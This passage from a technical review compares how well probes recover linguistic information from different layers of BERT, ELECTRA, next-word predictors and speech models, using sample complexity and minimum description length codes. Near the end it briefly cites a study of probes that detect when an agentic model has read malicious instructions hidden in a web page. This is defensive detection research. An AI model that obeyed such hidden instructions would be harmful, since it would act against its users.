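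Whitney and colleagues found such crossings in practice. Of three representations of handwritten digits, features from a model trained on the same kind of images had the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936. They also applied the method to part-of-speech tagging with ELMo's three layers. The table gives losses in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Embeddings (layer 0) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
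|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Loss with 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, the probe on layer 2 had a loss 0.13 higher than the probe on layer 1. With about a thousand times more data, the difference was only 0.01. Most of layer 2's disadvantage was therefore that its probe needed more examples to reach a similar loss.

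The last row is a measure that Whitney and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, the smallest number of examples with which the expected loss is at most a chosen target $\varepsilon$. By this measure, layer 2 needs about twice as many examples as layer 1, although the estimate is rough because the researchers trained probes at only a limited number of sizes. Their second measure, surplus description length, adds up the loss above the target over all training sizes:

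$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $L(n)$ is the expected held-out loss after $n$ examples. For a target of 0.1, it was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. Both measures give only a lower bound when the dataset is too small to reach the target, so they don't rank representations prematurely.

### Minimum description length

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, summarize the whole learning curve in one number. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must send the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident, correct probe makes the message short.

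The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also account for the cost of learning it. The online code does this by sending the data in growing portions:

1. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next portion.
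4. Both sides train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived.

If the portions end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the activations and $y$ for the labels. In practice, the first portion ends at 0.1% of the data, and the later ones end at 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100%.

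Suppose there are 100 examples, four possible labels and two layers to compare. The bits per label are invented.

| Portion | Examples the probe has learned from | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | none | 10 × 2.0 = 20 bits | 10 × 2.0 = 20 bits |
| 11–20 | 10 | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | 10 × 1.8 = 18 |
| 21–50 | 20 | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | 30 × 1.2 = 36 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
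| Total | | 76 bits | 94 bits |

Both probes do equally well on the last portion, so comparing their final scores would show no difference. Layer B has a longer code because its probe learned more slowly.

Compression compares this total with the cost of sending every label without a probe:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L}$$

where $L$ is the code length. Sending all the labels in the example without a probe costs 200 bits, so the compression is 2.6 for layer A and 2.1 for layer B.

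The variational code accounts for the probe directly, by adding the cost of describing its weights to the cost of the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[-\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the weights $\theta$ that both sides agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. A weight that can take a wide range of values without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits. Training minimises the sum and removes units whose weights take more bits to encode than they save in the rest of the sum.

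### Code lengths for ELMo's layers

Voita and Titov used both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, which gives each distinct word a random tag. The table lists the real task first and the control task second, with code lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code | Compression (online) | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 29.5 / 16.9 | 163 / 267 |
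| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 53.1 / 9.9 | 85 / 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 44.3 / 7.1 | 103 / 612 |

On the embeddings, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code because the probe could memorise them only with many examples or many weights. After training with the variational code on layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 of their 1,000 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

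Layers 1 and 2 have nearly the same accuracy, and which one scores higher depends on the random seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48 to 97.31 with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48 to 97.38 with another. Layer 1's code, however, was clearly shorter with all five seeds. It was also shorter in ten versions of the probe, where the online code ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for layer 1 and from 107 to 116 for layer 2. A probe can therefore learn reliably more easily from one layer than from another even when their accuracies are too close to rank.

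Voita and Titov also applied the codes to seven of the eight edge-probing tasks, using a slightly different ELMo model. The table shows the change from layer 1 to layer 2, with the largest training set first.

| Task | Accuracy | Compression (online) | Compression (variational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 → 97.5 | 58.8 → 52.3 | 54.0 → 44.7 |
| Constituents | 86.4 → 85.1 | 15.6 → 13.1 | 14.7 → 12.3 |
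| Semantic roles | 91.9 → 90.2 | 16.7 → 14.4 | 15.5 → 13.0 |
| Coreference | 92.9 → 92.2 | 4.0 → 3.7 | 4.0 → 3.6 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 → 92.8 | 15.1 → 13.7 | 14.0 → 11.9 |
| Entities | 95.0 → 95.3 | 19.8 → 19.9 | 19.3 → 17.7 |
| Relations | 75.2 → 77.0 | 3.2 → 3.3 | 3.6 → 3.4 |

Layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks by the variational code, but it is marginally better for entities and relations by the online code and in accuracy, although Voita and Titov write that it is worse for all tasks. Entities and relations have the two smallest training sets in the table, so here too the drops don't appear where data are scarcest. Again, this may be because both tasks benefit more from the upper layer.

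The codes have practical weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues found that the online code depends on the order of the examples, and that its first probes sometimes do worse than sending the labels without a probe. With a uniform prior, their variational probes usually failed by giving every input the same label. Code length also depends on dataset size. In Whitney and colleagues' ELMo experiment, the embeddings had the shortest code with 461 examples, and layer 1 had the shortest with 474,838.

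### What a longer code can mean

Distracting features lengthen the online code because a probe trained on few examples easily fits accidental patterns. It then gives some of the next labels a low probability, and each of these labels takes many bits to encode. The extra length is largest in the early portions and shrinks as the sample grows, just as more training data reduces the harm from weak features in Trunk's example.

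Information that is hard to extract can produce the same curve. A small network needs more examples to learn that a label depends on whether two numbers have the same sign than to learn to read the label from one number, so its predictions are poor at first and become good later. Layer B's 94 bits in the worked example could come from a simple signal among many distracting features or from a complicated signal with no distracting features. Lost information is easier to recognise because it also increases the number of bits needed to encode the last portions.

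Comparing the online and variational codes might help distinguish distracting inputs from a signal that is harder to extract. Distracting inputs should lengthen the variational code less than the online code, because the variational code can remove them, whereas a complicated signal should lengthen both. From layer 1 to layer 2 of ELMo, the online code for part of speech grew by 20% and the variational code by 21%. The trained variational probe also kept 750 of 1,024 inputs on layer 2, compared with 664 on layer 1. These results suggest that part of speech is harder to extract from layer 2, not that the layer adds more noise, but the comparison wasn't designed to test this.

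An experimenter could apply the method to the drop in BERT by computing the online code for cumulative probes up to layers 22, 23 and 24, with several seeds. If the last layers cause the probe to fit noise, adding them should lengthen the early portions of the code and leave the last ones nearly unchanged. If the late portions also grow, the probe is failing to use information still available in the lower layers. Earlier work has used compression to compare BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA (a model trained to spot replaced words), but only with probes on single layers.

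## Do models with other training objectives show the same drop?

If BERT's last layers add distracting features because those layers are used for word prediction, the drop should shrink or appear at different layers in models trained on a different task. Most studies that compare such models use single-layer probes, so they don't directly test the drop that Tenney and colleagues saw with cumulative probes.

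### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet (which predicts words in varying orders) and ELECTRA. ELECTRA is trained alongside a second network that fills masked positions with plausible words, and it classifies each token as original or replaced.

They trained a separate probe on each layer and measured compression with the online code. The table gives the compression at the best layer, with that layer's number in brackets, followed by the compression at layer 12.

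| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 15.25 (8) → 11.06 | 14.13 (6) → 7.26 | 16.15 (8) → 13.62 |
| Entities | 16.87 (9) → 15.64 | 15.46 (4) → 10.84 | 16.88 (6) → 14.10 |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (7) → 11.46 | 13.32 (4) → 8.40 | 14.44 (7) → 12.47 |
| Coreference | 4.58 (9) → 4.09 | 3.97 (9) → 2.82 | 5.88 (10) → 4.76 |
| Relations | 3.04 (9) → 2.57 | 2.97 (10) → 2.33 | 3.37 (8) → 2.57 |

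Compression falls towards the last layer in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA on all five tasks, so the single-layer drop is not specific to masked-word prediction. Averaged over the tasks, compression at layer 12 is 16% below that of the best layer in BERT, 33% below in XLNet and 18% below in ELECTRA.

ELECTRA's drop is about as large as BERT's, but it comes later. By layer 11, ELECTRA has dropped an average of 7% from its peak, and BERT has dropped 11%. From layer 11 to layer 12, ELECTRA drops another 12% and BERT only 6%. This final drop is steeper in ELECTRA than in BERT for every task.

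Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. They base this on the centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by each layer's compression. A model with the same compression at every layer would have a centre of 6. The centres calculated from their figures range from 6.0 to 6.4 for XLNet, 6.3 to 6.6 for BERT, and 6.4 to 6.8 for ELECTRA. XLNet's centre is lower than BERT's in all five tasks. The difference between BERT and ELECTRA is less consistent. It never exceeds 0.3 of a layer, and for entities BERT's centre is higher, at 6.5 compared with 6.4.

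### Is the difficulty of the training task the cause?

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that harder training tasks push linguistic information into deeper layers. They regard recovering the input words, which BERT and XLNet are trained to do, as a surface task. Spotting replaced words, ELECTRA's task, depends more on meaning and context, so its training is more likely to keep such information in the deeper layers.

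How much context the final vectors must keep may explain the order of the three models better than the difficulty of their training tasks, which can't explain it alone. Fayyaz and colleagues describe XLNet's task as harder than BERT's, because the next word to predict may be at any position, yet XLNet's information lies in earlier layers.

ELECTRA's steep drop at the last layer also has a simpler possible explanation. The final layer only has to support one yes-or-no decision per token, which a single direction in the vector can encode. Training doesn't reward that layer for keeping information about parts of speech or entity types beyond what the decision needs. If this is right, a final layer could lose accessible information under almost any training task, whether or not it has to reconstruct words.

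The three models differ in more than their tasks. XLNet has a different architecture, with two streams of attention, and it doesn't learn to predict whether one sentence follows another. ELECTRA gets a training signal from every token, whereas BERT gets one only from the 15% it has to predict. Even between models that both learn by predicting masked words, the best layers can differ. De Vries and colleagues found that the most informative layers were consistently earlier in multilingual BERT than in a Dutch BERT.

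Changing the task within one model gives a cleaner comparison. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them again. Compression at the last layer fell in 14 of the 15 cases. In XLNet it fell from 7.26 to 3.08 for dependencies and from 10.84 to 5.38 for entities, while the embeddings hardly changed. It rose only for relations in BERT, from 2.57 to 2.69.

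The architecture and pretraining were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the new task must have caused these changes. MNLI requires only one decision per sentence pair, which the models made from the average of all the token vectors. Training therefore did little to preserve details about individual words in the last layers. This supports the idea that the final layers adapt to the task the model is trained on.

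Fayyaz and colleagues also trained probes on a scalar mix of all the layers, though not on mixes that stop at a lower layer. The probes' average F1 over the five tasks was 90.5 for BERT and 90.7 for XLNet, even though XLNet's single-layer compression fell about twice as far as BERT's. A steep fall in single layers is therefore a poor guide to how well a mix will do.

### Models that predict the next word

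Most large language models predict the next word from the words before it. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several such models, including Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings. They also tested BERT and Mamba, a model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

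This is again a single-layer result, and choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores favours the intermediate ones. But overfitted probes can't explain the whole drop, because the benchmark includes clustering and reranking tasks, which compare the vectors directly without training a classifier on labels.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the pretraining task, while intermediate layers discard noise and keep enough information. Their main evidence is an entropy that measures how many directions a set of vectors uses:

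$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th principal direction. If one direction accounts for nearly all of that length, the entropy $S$ is close to zero. In next-word predictors, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the top, while in BERT it changed much less.

But a layer can have low entropy without having discarded noise. Li and Subramani found models in which one or two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the middle layers. One dominant dimension can produce low entropy while the other dimensions keep both useful information and noise.

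Li and Subramani also probed single layers, and their curves depend more on what the probe predicts than on the model's training objective. In both BERT and the next-word predictors, probes could recover inflection through the last layer, but they recovered word identity less well in deeper layers. Word identity declined most in DeBERTa-v3-large, which, like ELECTRA, is trained to detect replaced words. This decline fits the training task, since the model never has to predict the word at its output.

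BERT is trained to predict masked words, so Voita and colleagues' experiments suggest that its top layers should recover information about the word. But Li and Subramani describe a consistent decline and make no exception for BERT. Their probes have to choose among thousands of dictionary forms, while Voita and colleagues looked at which vectors lie close together, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

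The final layers may specialise in producing the output, but *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) suggests that this stage doesn't take up a fixed share of the network, at least for probes that detect false answers. The median best layer was 9 layers before the end in a 28-layer Qwen3 model, 11 in a 36-layer model, and either 7 or 11 in a 64-layer model, depending on which token the probe used. If the distance grew in proportion to depth, it would be about 21 layers in the largest model. The distance also varied by dataset, from 3 to 15 layers, so the training objective doesn't determine the best layer by itself.

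### Inside the last layer

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed both layer outputs and vectors within each layer, such as those after its attention step or inside its feed-forward network. They trained more than 144,000 linear probes on language and vision models, each on one location, and compared them with a probe on the final layer's output.

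In language models, the normalised vector entering the feed-forward network at 60% of the depth was a good fixed choice of location. On average, it gave 86% of the improvement available from the best location, so intermediate layers were better here too.

The vision results are harder to explain as a simple loss of information in the last layers. The 15 models included some trained on labelled images and others trained without labels. The best place to probe was most often inside the final layer's feed-forward network, rather than at the layer's output. A probe there beat the usual one in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. Some information that seems missing from the last layer's output is therefore still easy to extract one step earlier. These inner vectors also generally have more dimensions than the output vectors, so the probes did better even though they had more inputs.

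The difference between the training and test data also mattered. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on increasingly distorted ones. As the distortion grew, the best location for a probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the final output increased. A probe's score at the last layer therefore depends partly on how closely the test data resembles the probe's training data, even when the model and its training task stay the same.

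### Turning the last layers down

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, studied this kind of shift in four fine-tuned next-word predictors, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to continue a number sequence that rises by a fixed step and wraps around at a limit $K$, with a random number attached to each element. All training sequences had $K = 13$. The test included these and sequences with other limits between 5 and 25. They tested each layer by taking the model's prediction directly from it.

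| Layer | Accuracy with the trained limit | Accuracy with other limits | Estimated information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 0.272 |
| 11 | 79.2% | 52.7% | 0.248 |
| 12 | 93.2% | 50.0% | 0.019 |

The last two layers raised the score by 40 points on familiar sequences but lowered it by 7 on unfamiliar ones. This looks like probe overfitting, but here the model itself had been trained on the task's answers. BERT was never trained on the probing labels, so its frozen layers can't have memorised them in this way.

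The information estimates in the last column can't be taken literally. At layer 12 the model answered 72% of all the questions correctly, which is possible only if the layer holds more than a bit of information about the answer. The estimate compares distances between the layer's vectors with distances between the embeddings of the correct answers, so its collapse at layer 12 probably reflects a change in how the vectors are arranged rather than a loss of information.

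Chang and colleagues then froze the models and gave each layer one adjustable number, $\beta_\ell$, to scale what the layer adds:

$$\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{z}^{(\ell-1)} + \beta_\ell\,\mathrm{block}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathbf{z}^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{block}^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's computation. All the $\beta$'s started at 1. Chang and colleagues found that the final layers' $\beta$'s were relatively high after training on familiar data and lower after training on shifted data. On a set of common-sense questions, training the $\beta$'s on shifted data raised Llama's accuracy on such data from 0% to 21.1%.

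This resembles a scalar mix, because the final vector is the sum of the embeddings and every layer's scaled contribution. If $\beta$ is zero for the last layer, the model's output comes from the layer below. But changing $\beta$ for a lower layer also changes the input to every later layer, and no new classifier is added. The experiment shows that scaling down late layers can help when the data change, but it isn't a cumulative probe and doesn't reproduce the 2019 drop.

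### How the choice of input changes the best layer

How researchers obtain a word's vector can matter as much as which model they use. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) reports linear probes trained on single layers of ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete a word is or how early children learn it. Five of the models were encoders, including BERT-large, and five were next-word predictors with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

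They presented each word in three ways: alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 natural sentences, over which they averaged its vectors. With the word alone, scores varied more across layers and peaked later. In the two versions with context, scores stayed at 80% to 90% of the peak across large parts of the network. The extraction method changed the results about as much as switching to another model did, so a single study can't establish the best layer for a property.

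By Tikhomirova and Wulff's main measure, the final layer was never the best one for any property in any model. The measure is a form of selectivity:

$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

$R^2_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on held-out words, and $R^2_{\text{rand}}$ is its score after the values were shuffled among the words. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. $R^2_{\text{rand}}$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, because a probe that fits random values makes poor predictions for new words.

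These shuffled scores measure overfitting directly, but subtracting them from the real scores gives a higher selectivity when the probe overfits more. Suppose a probe scores 0.50 on the real values at two layers, and on the shuffled values it scores −0.05 at the first layer and −0.20 at the second. Its selectivity is 0.55 at the first layer and 0.70 at the second, even though it overfits more at the second.

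In the encoders, only 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the last fifth of the network, but 30% of the best layers by raw score were, more than the 20% an even spread would give. In the next-word predictors, the share was below 1% by either measure, so their late decline doesn't depend on which measure is used.

Probes on the late layers don't seem especially prone to overfitting. Scores in the last fifth of the encoders were on average 0.054 below the best layer by selectivity, but only 0.027 below it by raw score, so the shuffled scores in the late layers must be closer to zero than those at the most selective layers. This evidence is weak, because choosing the most selective layer favours layers with very negative shuffled scores. The probes also had a strong penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting more in layers whose vectors are short.

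### Speech models with different targets

Speech encoders offer a better controlled test of the training objective. de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on the same 831 hours of spoken Dutch. All had 12 transformer layers on top of a small network that processes the sound. They differed mainly in what they had to predict for masked stretches of speech:

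- Wav2Vec2 had to pick out the correct sound representation from a set of wrong ones.
- The first version of HuBERT had to predict labels made by grouping similar sounds.
- The second version of HuBERT had to predict labels made by grouping the vectors from layer 6 of the first version.

In Wav2Vec2 and the first HuBERT, information about words and syntax was concentrated around layer 7 and dropped in the final layers. The second HuBERT kept information about speech sounds, syllables and word forms through the final layers. Its labels came from vectors that already reflected these units, so training it to predict the labels favored preserving this information. In the same model, information about meaning and syntax peaked earlier and still dropped at the end. Two models with different random starting weights gave very similar results for each target.

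The comparison of the two HuBERT versions is the clearest evidence that the training target determines which information stays accessible in the last layers. Both versions have the same architecture and training data, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues compared them after the same number of training steps. They also cite earlier work in which Wav2Vec2 kept linguistic features into its final layers after fine-tuning for transcription.

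All the measurements come from single layers, and some use no trained probe. The measure of meaning, for example, compares distances between a model's word vectors with distances between fastText vectors. Its fall at the top of the second HuBERT suggests that the layer itself arranges words less by meaning, since there was no classifier to overfit.

### Do late layers help when a probe combines several?

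Recent probes for large language models sometimes combine layers, usually to detect errors or attacks. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), a probe that combined several layers beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points in every model tested. Layers 15 to 32 mostly did better on their own than layers 0 to 5, so later layers were useful for this task. However, a combination without the last one or two layers might have done even better.

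*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) used probes to help decide which of several models should answer a question. On every dataset, a learned combination of the layers did better than a plain average of all of them. Dilution in the average would produce this result. The probes also did much worse with only 1,000 training examples.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes that detect whether a model has read malicious instructions hidden in other material, such as a web page. For a linear probe, concatenating three adjacent layers instead of using one lowered the average AUROC over four depths from 0.964 to 0.956. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

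A linear probe can ignore concatenated layers, so this is a real case of a trained probe doing worse with more input. However, the four scores fell by only 0.032 in total, and the lowest score fell from 0.948 to 0.921, so one poor run could account for most of the difference. A larger probe with residual connections improved from 0.897 to 0.909 when it received three layers. All the probes had the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may have suited some inputs better than others. The four depths ranged from layer 4 to layer 24, and the averages don't separate the effects of late and early layers.
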